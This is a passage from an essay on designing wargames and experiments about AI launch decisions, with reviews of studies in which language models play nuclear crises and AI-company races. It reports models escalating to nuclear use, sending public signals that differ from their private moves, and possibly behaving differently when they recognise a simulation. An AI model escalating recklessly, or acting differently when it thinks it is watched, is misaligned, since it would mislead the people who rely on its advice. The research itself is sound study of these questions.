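The claim in the paper's title comes from analyses that the researchers thought of after their planned tests had found nothing. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were more than 80 per cent higher if the rival had just done so, and this result held up in every version of the analysis. The evidence about falling behind is weaker. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, players chose Unsafe less often when they were further ahead, but the result was only just statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. The researchers also did not assign anyone to be behind. Players fell behind because of what they and their rivals had chosen earlier, so "drives" in the title is too strong.

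In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) randomised what players knew about a rival. They had 1,395 people play an online auction for a prize of 100 points in which both bidders pay their bids but only the higher bidder wins. Someone who has bid 95 against a rival's 100 loses 95 by giving up, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning, so bids can climb past the value of the prize. Some players faced a person and others an AI agent. Separately, the researchers varied what they told players about the opponent, without telling them anything false.

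With the actual opponent held constant, telling players that they were or might be facing a human raised the typical final price by 6.7 points. Mentioning an AI trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8 points, while calling the opponent just "an AI" had no detectable effect. An auction is very different from a product launch, but the experiment shows that what people are told about a rival can change how hard they compete, even when the rival's behaviour stays the same.

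### An experiment on a launch

None of these experiments has players decide whether to release a finished AI model. One that did could use 12 people per run, with five leading a lab, four leading its rival and three playing officials. The lab would have the same model, worrying test results and cash in every run, and its rival would always be two months ahead. The experiment would have two versions, and the lab's briefing would reveal the rival's lead in only one of them.

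The players talk and bargain for an hour, and then the lab's team writes down "launch" or "delay". Only this first decision is compared between versions, because the facilitator has not yet ruled on anything and so adjudication can't have caused any difference. Each facilitator should run both versions equally often, and the briefings should be in sealed envelopes so that the facilitator doesn't know at the start which version a group has.

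If the organisers tell some teams that a rival lab is two months ahead and tell others nothing about its progress, comparing the groups would measure the effect of knowing about the lead, not the effect of being behind. Teams that aren't told will still guess. If they imagine that the rival is six months ahead, learning that it is only two months ahead might calm them. The organisers could ask for these guesses after the decision. To study the effect of being behind, they would need a third version in which the lab can see that it is two months ahead.

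How many runs this takes depends on how large an effect the organisers want to be able to detect. Suppose 30 per cent of teams delay when they can see the rival's lead and 60 per cent when they can't. Researchers usually want 80 per cent power, meaning that four out of five such experiments would detect the difference, and a 5 per cent significance level, meaning that only one in 20 would report a difference if there were none. If *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two shares and *p* is their average, the number of runs needed per version is

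*n* = [1.96 √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))]² / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)².

The result is 42 runs per version, or 84 in all. With 12 people in each run, the experiment would need about 1,000 people. It would also take nearly twice as many games as the Intelligence Rising study covers in four years. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compares people with language models, drew on a wargame with 107 national security experts, enough for eight runs of the launch game.

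Smaller effects need far more people. If the share that delays differs by 15 points instead of 30, each version needs 163 runs.

| People per run | To detect 30% against 60% | To detect 30% against 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (lab, rival and officials) | 1,008 people | 3,912 people |
| 5 (the lab only) | 420 people | 1,630 people |
| 1 (a survey) | 84 people | 326 people |

An experiment that is too small can miss a real effect and exaggerate any effect it finds. With ten runs per version, the organisers would detect a true difference of 30 points only about a quarter of the time. The observed difference would have to be at least 40 points to be statistically significant, so any significant result would overstate the true difference.

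The organisers also need a decision that could go either way. If nobody delays in either version, as nobody did in the final turns of Intelligence Rising, the experiment can't show any effect of the rival's lead. The organisers could check for this in a few trial runs, then make the test results more alarming or the delay less damaging before the experiment begins.

### Smaller teams, surveys and online play

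The easiest way to use fewer players is to drop the rival and the officials and keep the five people who run the lab. Schneider and colleagues used a similar design, in which teams faced a written opponent and made one plan per crisis. Nobody adjudicated the results, so every team faced exactly the same situation. Schneider told The Record that groups of four to six allow rich discussion, and a lab team of that size could still argue about the test results. But the lab could no longer offer the rival a joint pause, or hear from an official that a delay order was coming.

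It is unclear how much limiting a game to one move affects its results. Schneider and colleagues worried that it would encourage players to use everything at once. They were partly reassured that many teams wrote conditional plans ("if they do this, we will do that") and some said they were saving their exploit for later. But a team may depart from its plan once a rival actually responds.

Surveys cost even less, but they also leave out the discussion, and people read them less carefully. When Schneider and colleagues gave the same scenario to survey respondents and to players of an online version of their game, 97.5 per cent of the players answered questions about it correctly, against 73 per cent of the respondents. In a launch survey, a quarter of the answers might come from people who had misunderstood the test results. These misunderstandings would probably hide a real effect more often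 than create a false one, though the SIGNAL results show that a survey can also produce a much larger effect than a game. A survey is still a good way to choose between several wordings of a briefing before paying for full runs.

Online play allows large samples with live opponents, but the players are mostly strangers doing a short task for a small reward. In the AI race experiment, 44 per cent of participants were South African and 11 per cent Polish. People can also leave an online game early. Reddie and Goldblum excluded any game that a player had left, which could have undermined the random assignment if more people had quit one version than the other. The two versions had 209 and 216 games left, so there is no sign of a large imbalance, but a launch experiment should report how many groups dropped out of each version.

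### Who should play

Organisers could recruit whoever was available if officials, experts and students all reacted the same way to a rival's lead. Reddie and Goldblum cite a 2022 review by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, *Re-assessing elite–public gaps in political behavior*, as finding little quantitative evidence that elites and ordinary people behave differently. In their own games, too, nuclear use was about as common in games with more players who had worked in national security, or who said they knew about nuclear issues, as in other games.

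A few differences did appear. Women were less likely than men to use nuclear weapons first, and players used high-yield weapons more in games with more national security workers. But Reddie and Goldblum tested six characteristics against several outcomes, and with that many tests one or two will often look significant by chance. They also counted people as "experts" if they reported relevant work or knowledge in an online form, which is a much looser standard than having advised a president.

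Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found a larger gap. They had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then see advice from an AI or a human analyst and decide whether to change their answer. The cadets changed their answers only a little more than half as often as a comparison group of 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser than for a less tested one, while testing made little difference to the public.

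Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain this. But the cadets started out better at the task, identifying 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds against the public's 52 per cent, so they had less reason to change their minds. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets and mostly before ChatGPT. Researchers can randomly assign advice but not whether someone is a cadet, so comparisons between types of player are always weaker than comparisons between versions.

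Players' training may affect their decisions more than their rank does. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Machine Problem* (2025) describes a simulation in which American national security decision-makers became less assertive when AI shaped a crisis, and the strength of this reaction depended on their training. Similarly, a lab's safety researchers and sales staff might react quite differently to a strange test result, even though both count as experts on AI.

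None of these comparisons included people who decide on releases at AI labs. For a launch experiment, it is probably best to run most games with students and professionals from related fields and a smaller number with lab staff, randomly assigning versions within each group. If the effect of the rival's lead has the same direction in both groups, the results from students and other professionals are at least not misleading. Showing that the two groups react differently would be much harder, because detecting a 30-point difference between the effects in two equally large groups takes about four times as many runs as detecting a single 30-point effect, or more than 300.

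Some questions require insiders as players, whatever the statistics show. Experiments with students can test whether a visible rival makes people hurry, but students don't know which meetings, contracts or promises to investors make a launch hard to stop.

### What control takes away

Many wargamers object that experiments remove the most valuable part of a game, which is the players' freedom to come up with their own options. In Intelligence Rising, the pauses that led to better endings came from unscripted negotiations. A team that can only tick "launch" or "delay" cannot propose joint testing with its rival or ask the government to pay for the lost time. The experiment would then measure precisely how players make a choice that real labs may not face in that form.

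Rautenbach (2025) replies in *Play to prevent* that chess allows deep creativity within strict rules. That is true, and players in SIGNAL asked one another for promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and made and broke alliances. But a chess player can't bring in a third player or change what counts as winning, as people in real negotiations do.

An experiment has to control only the start of the game and the way organisers measure the result. Play in between can be as free as in any other game. If a visible lead makes labs more likely to seek a deal, and the deal makes them delay, both steps are part of the effect of seeing the lead. However, free play can let other events in the hour of talks obscure the effect of the factor under study. If those events cut a 30-point difference to 15, the organisers need 326 runs instead of 84.

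Players can also surprise the designers of a tightly controlled game if they can write answers as well as tick boxes. In the second crisis, over 30 per cent of the teams that Schneider and colleagues had not given an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Some teams with a vulnerability proposed letting machines or junior commanders launch nuclear weapons, which made an accidental first strike more likely. In an experiment about launching an AI system, the team playing the lab could write a paragraph on what it would do and why before choosing a box. Coders who don't know which version of the game the team played could then read these paragraphs for options that the organisers had missed.

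It also helps to run a few open-ended games before the experiment. These can show which options players invent and what they argue about, and the organisers can then build the most common options into the experiment. If half the groups in the open games propose joint testing, the form should list "delay and test together" as a third option.

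## Games played by language models

The launch experiment would need about 1,000 people for its 84 runs. Language models could play the same number of runs within hours, which would remove the need to recruit chief executives. How informative the models' choices would be depends on who makes the decision in real life.

When a language model plays in place of the people who would make the real decision, its choices are useful evidence only if those people would choose in much the same way. If a model would make the real decision, the game tests the actual decision-maker, though in artificial surroundings. Many real decisions will probably fall between these cases, because executives and officials will ask a model for advice and sometimes follow it. A game about such decisions needs both people and models as players.

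### Experiments from 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models lead eight invented countries through 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another model then described the consequences. The researchers scored each action, from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for nuclear use. They tested five models in three scenarios, with ten games for each combination.

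Every model escalated at the start, and none had significantly de-escalated by the end. In the scenario that began without an attack, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Four of the models had been trained on human feedback. Nuclear strikes made up at most about 0.2 per cent of these models' actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one. A version of GPT-4 without that training used nuclear weapons in about 7 per cent of its actions, once explaining, "We have it! Let's use it." The countries' goals probably contributed to the escalation, because even in the scenario without an attack, some countries wanted to change the world order and others wanted to preserve it.

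Small changes to the instructions can more than halve such scores. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. Its average score fell by 48 per cent when they lowered the setting for randomness, and by 57 per cent when they asked it to write some thoughts on de-escalation before acting. They conclude that it is too early to restrict the use of such models in national security. But the result is also a reason not to read the scores as forecasts. In the original experiment, starting with an invasion raised GPT-4's average score by only about a fifth. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but adding fewer than 50 words of instruction may affect the scores more than whether a war has already begun.

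The later version of *Human vs. Machine* compares language models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president during a standoff near Taiwan, choosing from 21 actions over two moves. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same crisis, and each wrote an imagined discussion among six players before choosing. The models' choices did not differ significantly from the experts' on 16 of the 21 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. This is weak agreement, because a comparison with only 48 human teams would miss moderate differences.

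The simulated discussions were less convincing than the choices. Players rarely disagreed, which the study calls a "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the team did. A game about launching an AI system depends on the head of safety and the head of sales wanting different things, so models like these would leave out most of the argument.

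### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer game with three newer models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played each other six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. The models led two fictional nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Twelve of the games had a deadline at which the side that was ahead would win.

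Each turn, the model first assesses the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own judgement. It then forecasts the opponent's next action and rates its confidence in that forecast. Finally, it chooses a public signal of what it intends to do and a private action, and the two need not match. It picks both from 30 options, presented as descriptions without numbers, that range from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The two sides move simultaneously. The program occasionally replaces a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and tells only the side that made the move that it was unintended.

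The models reflect and forecast before they choose, so their reasoning can't be a justification invented afterwards, but it may not have driven the choice. In games without a deadline, for example, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then stayed passive.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), and 16 games escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. The rate of tactical use is about 76 per cent if we count each side separately.

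| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | Never | Twice, both through accidents | Once, by choice |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most under a deadline. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on the 19th, just before time ran out. It described the attack as "strictly limited" to military targets, but an accident turned it into all-out war. Gemini, its opponent, had predicted a conventional attack.

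GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models, and all six wins came in games with deadlines. If the wins had been spread at random across the 12 games, the chance of this would be about 1 in 33. That is fairly strong evidence that GPT-5.2 did better in games with deadlines, but Payne acknowledges that those games also had different crises, so the deadline may not be the whole cause.

No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. Payne finds this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but the rules explain much of the models' behavior. Each turn, the side that takes the more escalatory action generally gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead in territory wins. Whatever the opponent does, conceding therefore tends to leave a side with less territory than escalating would. Escalation does wear down a country's forces and risk accidents,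 but deaths don't affect who wins. Payne also takes GPT-5.2's defeats as support for the strategist Herman Kahn's idea that the side more willing to escalate gains leverage, but the games can't confirm that idea because it is built into the rules.

The 95 per cent figure is also hard to interpret because the study had no human players. In other studies, the rates for people range from about 73 per cent of games in SIGNAL to at most 21 per cent of teams in Schneider and colleagues' game. Because these rates vary so much between games, we can't tell whether Payne's models were unusually warlike unless people play the same game.

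### Training, rules or objectives?

Panda and Reddie argue that it is a "category error" to view games played entirely by models as wargaming. They think a wargame studies how people think under strategic pressure, so these games provide data on models rather than people. Payne also presents the results as a study of how models reason, but thinks such games could help us understand human crises once researchers know where models and people differ.

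Panda and Reddie attribute the escalation to training text. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to back down or end a nuclear war, so models have more escalatory reasoning to draw on. Rivera and colleagues had suggested something similar as an untested hypothesis.

A reply in War on the Rocks suggests another explanation, that models escalate because of the objectives a game gives them. In its game, AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players chose their own aims and avoided war, even after the organisers gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. The organisers then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used. But the organisers played only a few runs of each version and concede that these can't separate the two explanations. Their players could also write any move they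 liked, whereas Payne's chose from a list, which could also have affected the results.

Hogan and Brennen's game of hawks and doves, run in the Snow Globe software, provides stronger evidence about the effect of objectives. Players there also write their own moves, and hawks and doves differed only in their goals. Doves had to avoid war in all circumstances, while hawks could start one. Armed conflict broke out in one of 20 runs with two doves and 14 with two hawks. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap, but the result mainly shows that models act on permission to fight.

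Objectives and rules don't fully explain the models' behaviour, because models given the same ones behaved differently. In Payne's crisis over an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack in a 16-turn game. GPT-5.2, playing itself in the same crisis, never went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The classic texts on strategy can't easily explain this difference either, since all three models presumably learned from them. Most likely, the rules rewarded escalation, and each model's later training affected how readily it escalated.

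An experiment could test this by giving one side a firm objective in half the games and none in the rest, and by offering a list of moves in half of each group. Running each of the four versions 42 times, as in the launch experiment, would take 168 games per model. People should also play at least the two versions with a list of moves. If people escalated as much as the models when given the objective, there would be little reason to blame the models' training.

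Hogan and Brennen say that a game without people is strictly a "simulated wargame". The reply in War on the Rocks would use "wargame" for games with any kind of decision-maker, because people and AI may increasingly decide together. Payne's game meets Rubel's test for a wargame better than RAND's exercises with officials do, because its players' decisions change events. But no person learns from playing it or can challenge its premises in a debrief. "Simulated wargame" is a good name because it makes clear that no person made the decisions.

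### A thousand runs of one model

Suppose that 40 per cent of real labs in the launch scenario would delay, and that a model playing the lab delays 70 per cent of the time. The difference of 30 points is the model's bias. The results also contain random error, because a limited number of runs won't come out at exactly 70 per cent. If *p* is the model's rate of delay, *n* the number of runs and *b* the bias, the typical total error is

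√(*b*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

More runs shrink only the second term.

| Who plays | Runs | Random error | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who decide as real labs would | 20 | 11 points | 0 | 11 points |
| One model | 20 | 10 points | 30 points | 32 points |
| One model | 100 | 5 points | 30 points | 30 points |
| One model | 1,000 | 1 point | 30 points | 30 points |

Twenty games with the right people would therefore be more accurate than a thousand with this model. The reply in War on the Rocks compares repeated runs to weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. Human players have biases too. Adding models from other companies helps only where their biases differ, and models trained on similar text probably share some.

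A model's constant bias, like a human player's, cancels out when organisers compare two versions of a game, unless the model almost always makes the same choice. But a model may also react to the wrong details of a scenario. *Human vs. Machine* found that the training level of a ship's crew affected GPT-3.5's choices but had no detectable effect on the experts'. Like the experts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o responded only to China's posture.

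### People and models in the same game

George Mason University's National Security Institute has run two games that put a model against people. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes the first, held in December 2023. GPT-4 and a group of people separately played the same committee of American officials in a crisis over Taiwan, while institute staff played China against each.

The human committee threatened force, used cyberattacks and escorted ships through the strait, while GPT-4 preferred talks and defensive measures. China backed down against the humans, but against GPT-4 it attacked two Taiwan-held island groups to prepare for an invasion. GPT-4's behaviour was the opposite of the warlike behaviour in other studies, but the humans and GPT-4 each played only one game. The China team also heard some of the human committee's discussions, and its American members may have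 responded as Americans would.

The more useful finding is that GPT-4 proposed evacuation plans and a public communications strategy that the human committee had not considered. The committee members said afterwards that they would probably have considered such ideas, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had suggested them. But GPT-4 also ignored some of the questions it was asked. A lab's executives might similarly benefit from the extra options a model suggests, but miss whatever it leaves out.

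In the second game, the Arctic crisis with NATO defence attachés, ChatGPT played Russia in a dispute over a drilling platform near Norway's Svalbard islands. According to the National Security Institute, ChatGPT invented a legal justification for the platform that led the allies to argue about how to respond. Experts on Russia found its play coherent but too rational, since it never made a nuclear threat or lashed out. The organisers' instructions penalised escalation, so the game can't show how cautious the model would have been without that penalty.

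Participants also noticed that the AI seemed to apply pressure whatever NATO did. That would be a serious fault in a model playing a rival lab, because the other lab gains nothing by offering a joint pause if the rival will launch regardless. Organisers can check for this by replaying one turn several times, changing only the other lab's move, and seeing whether the rival's response changes.

Snow Globe makes it easier to organise games that mix people and models, because a person can take over any role through a web page. For example, a person could play a chief executive who combines separate answers from a lawyer, a head of safety and a head of sales, all played by models. Hogan and Brennen found that a model with a lawyer's persona was more likely to mention legal compliance, while a "data scientist" more often raised the training data. Such personas may produce a useful range of concerns,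 but they may not capture how real staff would act, such as a head of safety threatening to resign.

Organisers could study how AI advice affects launch decisions by giving half the human lab teams a model as an adviser and comparing how often each group delays the launch. With teams of five, detecting a rise from 30 to 60 per cent in the share of teams that delay would still take 420 people. Organisers can't reduce that number by replacing people with models, because the experiment measures how people respond to the advice.

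### Models as AI companies

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to simulating AI labs. Seven models played a race between AI companies in which Unsafe development is faster but can make the winner lose everything. Fernández Domingos and Han, who also worked on this study, had earlier run the same game with people, and the study compares the models with those participants.

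| Player | Share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The seven models average about 51 per cent, close to the human figure, but the similarity depends on which models the researchers included. Without the three from Google, the average would be about 32 per cent.

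Even GPT-5.4-nano, which nearly matched people's average, didn't play as they did. Pham and colleagues used a program to group similar races and found eleven common patterns. People's races included all eleven, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's fitted none. All of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two patterns, both of which begin with each side choosing Safe. A game with 60 copies of Claude Opus 5 would therefore miss most of the ways people race.

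Changing the persona could also reverse a result. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading, which is consistent with the claim that falling behind makes companies reckless. With a risk-seeking persona, it chose Unsafe 50 per cent of the time when last and 63 per cent when leading. An organiser who tried only one of these personas could have reported its pattern as a fact about AI races.

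Models can also make plausible moves without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent. Larger models may do much better, but Pham and colleagues don't report this test for them.

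### Checks before a model plays a lab or a state

Before using a model to play a lab in the launch game, organisers should compare it with people who have played the same version. They should check whether knowing the rival's lead changes the model's decisions in the same direction as people's decisions, and by as much. Organisers could adjust the prompt until the model reproduced any human result, so they should then fix the prompt, have the model play a new version and publish its results before people play it. If those results accurately predict what people do, organisers could use models to try dozens more variations and have people replay the few that look most important.

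Human comparisons are harder to get when a model plays a state. Chinese officials are unlikely to play 84 runs, and experts reviewing a model's moves, as they did in the Arctic game, can only judge whether the moves seem plausible. Games in which a model plays the Chinese government can suggest responses that a lab or another government hasn't considered, but they can't show which responses are likely.

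Organisers should also use models from several companies and report each model's results separately. The labs that train the models are actors in these games, and training may have biased a model in favour of its maker. Renaming the lab in some runs would show whether this bias affects the model's decisions.

Wording needs similar treatment. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites work in which models changed their decisions when researchers reworded a crisis or ran it again. It also cites a finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all of Payne's games were in English. The launch game should at least vary the order of the options and the lab's objective. One version could ask the model to maximise the company's value, another could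 ask it to follow the company's published safety policy, and a third could set no objective. If the model launches in 80 per cent of runs with the first objective and 20 per cent with the second, its decisions mostly reflect the organisers' instructions.

A model that stands in for human players does not need to be deceived about being in a game, because human players know they are in one. But a model's behaviour in an obvious game may be a misleading guide to how it would advise a real lab. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation. The models may still have recognised that the scenario was a simulation, since the countries had names such as Red and Purple.

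Organisers could give the record of a game to a fresh copy of the model and ask how likely the events are to be real. Asking a copy avoids making the player suspicious. They could also run one version that is openly labelled as a game and another that presents the same decision in ordinary company documents. A large difference between the results of the two versions would be a reason not to apply them to real advice.

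Organisers can also use models to test a game's rules before inviting human players, which doesn't require any resemblance to people or to real conditions. They can tell the models to win and have them play the launch game a few hundred times. If the winning strategy is always to launch at once, the rules probably favour launching, and the organisers can fix them before 1,000 people take part.

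## Game results compared with real decisions

The most direct way to test whether games predict decisions is to have people play out a real dispute without knowing how it ended, then compare their decision with the actual one. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong did this in a series of experiments. Green (2005) brings together results for eight conflicts in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*.

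Students read a disguised description of a conflict, then played the people involved and interacted until they reached a decision. A second group of students and a group of game theorists, who specialise in the mathematics of strategic choice, read the same material and, without role-playing, picked the decision they thought most likely from a list. Green excluded anyone who recognised the conflict.

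| Conflict | Picking at random | Students' guesses | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' union against the government, over public funds | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players against team owners, over pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker trying to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company's hostile bid for a smaller one | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
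| Managers divided over buying costly new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Employee disputing a pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria close to war over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The role-players were more accurate than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be about 1 in 256. Neither experience nor spending longer on the task made the game theorists more accurate. When Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, managers and others beforehand how accurate each group would be, the typical answer was 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for role-players.

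A single group of role-players was still wrong nearly four times in ten, but the most common decision among the groups matched the real one in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three of eight for the game theorists. This is a good argument for running a game about a launch ten times rather than once.

It is less certain that the result applies to other decisions. Accuracy ranged from 29 to 90 per cent across the eight conflicts. Even if these had been a random sample of all conflicts, the true average could lie anywhere between about 45 and 79 per cent, and Green instead chose conflicts with readily available information. Green also compiled most of the lists of options after the conflicts had ended, so the real decision was always on the list, or close to something on it. Someone forecasting a lab's next decision might omit the option the lab eventually chooses.

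Other researchers objected that game theorists might do better on suitable conflicts. Green therefore added three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists had analysed in print. The game theorists' accuracy rose to 39 per cent on these, but the role-players scored 63 per cent. There is no sign that the game theorists built formal models, so the experiments compare role-players with experts' judgement, not with game theory itself. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, argued that some features of Green's first study had favoured the game theorists. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, later reported 60 per cent accuracy for role-players over nine conflicts. These follow-ups come from the same two researchers and reuse many of the same conflicts, so an independent team still needs to repeat the work.

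The averages also exclude the case most like a deployment decision. Green's first study included the Panalba case, in which a drug's maker had to decide what to do after learning that the drug was dangerous. Armstrong dropped the case because the company, as described, didn't interact with anyone else, and Green then dropped it too. The 62 per cent figure therefore applies to parties dealing with each other, such as two labs discussing a joint pause or a lab negotiating with a regulator. It is weaker evidence about a lab deciding alone whether to launch.

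### Vietnam

The Pentagon's SIGMA games, played between 1962 and 1967, are perhaps the most famous example of wargames whose results came true. The Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* (1964) describes how three teams of about 15 people from the government, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies spent four days in April 1964 testing American plans for escalation. Another game that September ended with the American team still bombing North Vietnam while South Vietnam was worse off than ever.

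*The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) finds that the series produced much the same result even when the players and rules changed. In the games, bombing didn't break North Vietnam, and American troops, once sent, would stay for a long time. In the war, the United States began sustained bombing in early 1965 and had about half a million troops in Vietnam by the end of 1967, but Saigon fell in 1975.

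The Hoover Institution (2024) credits the games with predicting the dates on which the bombing would start and Marines would land at Da Nang. But in the September game, the president's decision to send Marines and order a permanent base at Da Nang on 26 February 1965 was part of the background story rather than a move by the players. If this is the prediction being credited, it came from the scenario's writers, who could draw on existing military plans. The same game ended with American air strikes on China and a confrontation with a Chinese division in Laos, neither of which happened.

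The games' central result also depended on the umpires, who were free to decide what the bombing achieved. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, complained that they gave air power too little weight. He was wrong about the war, but it was reasonable to question the umpires' judgment.

It is unclear who acted on the results. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, to President Lyndon Johnson. Robert Johnson, a State Department official who led a wider study that included the September game, thought the president had probably read that study's findings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985), Robert Johnson's committee had doubted the case for bombing from the start but had no better strategy to offer. Policymakers escalated anyway because they expected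 a negotiated settlement to hand South Vietnam to the Communists. Some may have believed the warning and still preferred to take the risk.

### The Pacific

Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College ended each year with a month-long "Big Game", usually against Japan. The Navy's early plan was to steam straight across the Pacific and win one great battle. Harvard Political Review's *Games Without Frontiers* recounts how the plan kept failing in the games, because the fleet arrived far from its bases and Manila fell before the fleet got there. By the mid-1930s, the Navy had adopted a slower advance, and aircraft, amphibious landings and supply had a larger role in the games.

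The war against Japan broadly followed that slower plan, but the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Recapturing the Interwar Navy's Strategic Magic* lists carrier task forces, unrestricted submarine warfare and the atomic bomb as major departures from it. This differs greatly from the best-known verdict on the games, which came from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet. He said in 1960 that nothing in the war had been a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. He was speaking at the college, and Sea History (2020) notes that he was "playing to his audience".

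People acted on these games, but slowly. The old plan's faults were evident by 1933, but players kept testing it. The political scientist Reid Pauly told the Harvard Political Review that officials with a stake in defending Manila had opposed any change. The games alone cannot explain the victory. Wong describes in *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* how German and Japanese officers also relied heavily on wargames, and both countries lost.

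### A pandemic exercise

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran the Crimson Contagion exercise from January to August 2019 with other federal agencies and a dozen states. In the scenario, a new influenza virus spreads from China and kills 586,000 Americans. According to the draft report, which The New York Times obtained and described in March 2020, agencies were unsure who was in charge, and the country couldn't quickly produce enough masks, ventilators and other supplies.

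Covid-19 exposed the same problems within months. The exercise's useful results concerned the government's real supplies and lines of authority, which would have mattered in any serious pandemic. It did not predict the pandemic itself, because the organisers had put one in the scenario. The White House later cited a September 2019 executive order on influenza vaccines as its response, but those vaccines were no help against a coronavirus. However, the draft report was dated October 2019, so the government had very little time to build up stocks.

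### Why remembered successes mislead

People remember these three exercises because of what happened afterwards. The Pentagon played four or five political-military games a year during the 1960s, and hardly anyone now writes about the ones whose crises never happened. To judge how well such games predict events, a historian would have to start from the full list of games.

A long report also gives readers many chances to find a statement that matches later events. Suppose a game's report contains 20 definite statements about the future, and each has a 30 per cent chance of coming true whatever the game was like. The chance that at least three come true is 96 per cent. A writer who quotes only those three can make almost any game seem to have predicted the future.

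A warning that people heed also tends to look like a failed prediction. If the pandemic had come a few years later, and the government had heeded Crimson Contagion and stockpiled masks by then, the exercise's warning about shortages would now look like a false alarm. Counting fulfilled warnings therefore favours the ones that people ignored.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme, values games for the reasoning they reveal and thinks it is a mistake to judge them by whether they predicted the future correctly. That is reasonable for a historian reading old games, but the reasoning in a game can also be wrong, and anyone who uses a game to argue that labs will launch is making a prediction that others can fairly check against what labs do.

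### Twenty-six nuclear games

Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, searched the records of 26 American political-military games from 1958 to 1972, many of them with senior officials as players, for the reasons players gave for not using nuclear weapons. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, gives the counts.

| Reason for restraint | Games in which players gave it |
|---|---|
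| Fear of retaliation or escalation | 12 |
| No military need | 9 |
| Harm to reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 |
| Not wanting to set a precedent | 1 |

It took more than one game to show that officials talked a lot about retaliation and little about morality. The records were also unusually good, because the players explained their decisions in long discussions afterwards and the government had less reason to keep invented crises secret than real ones.

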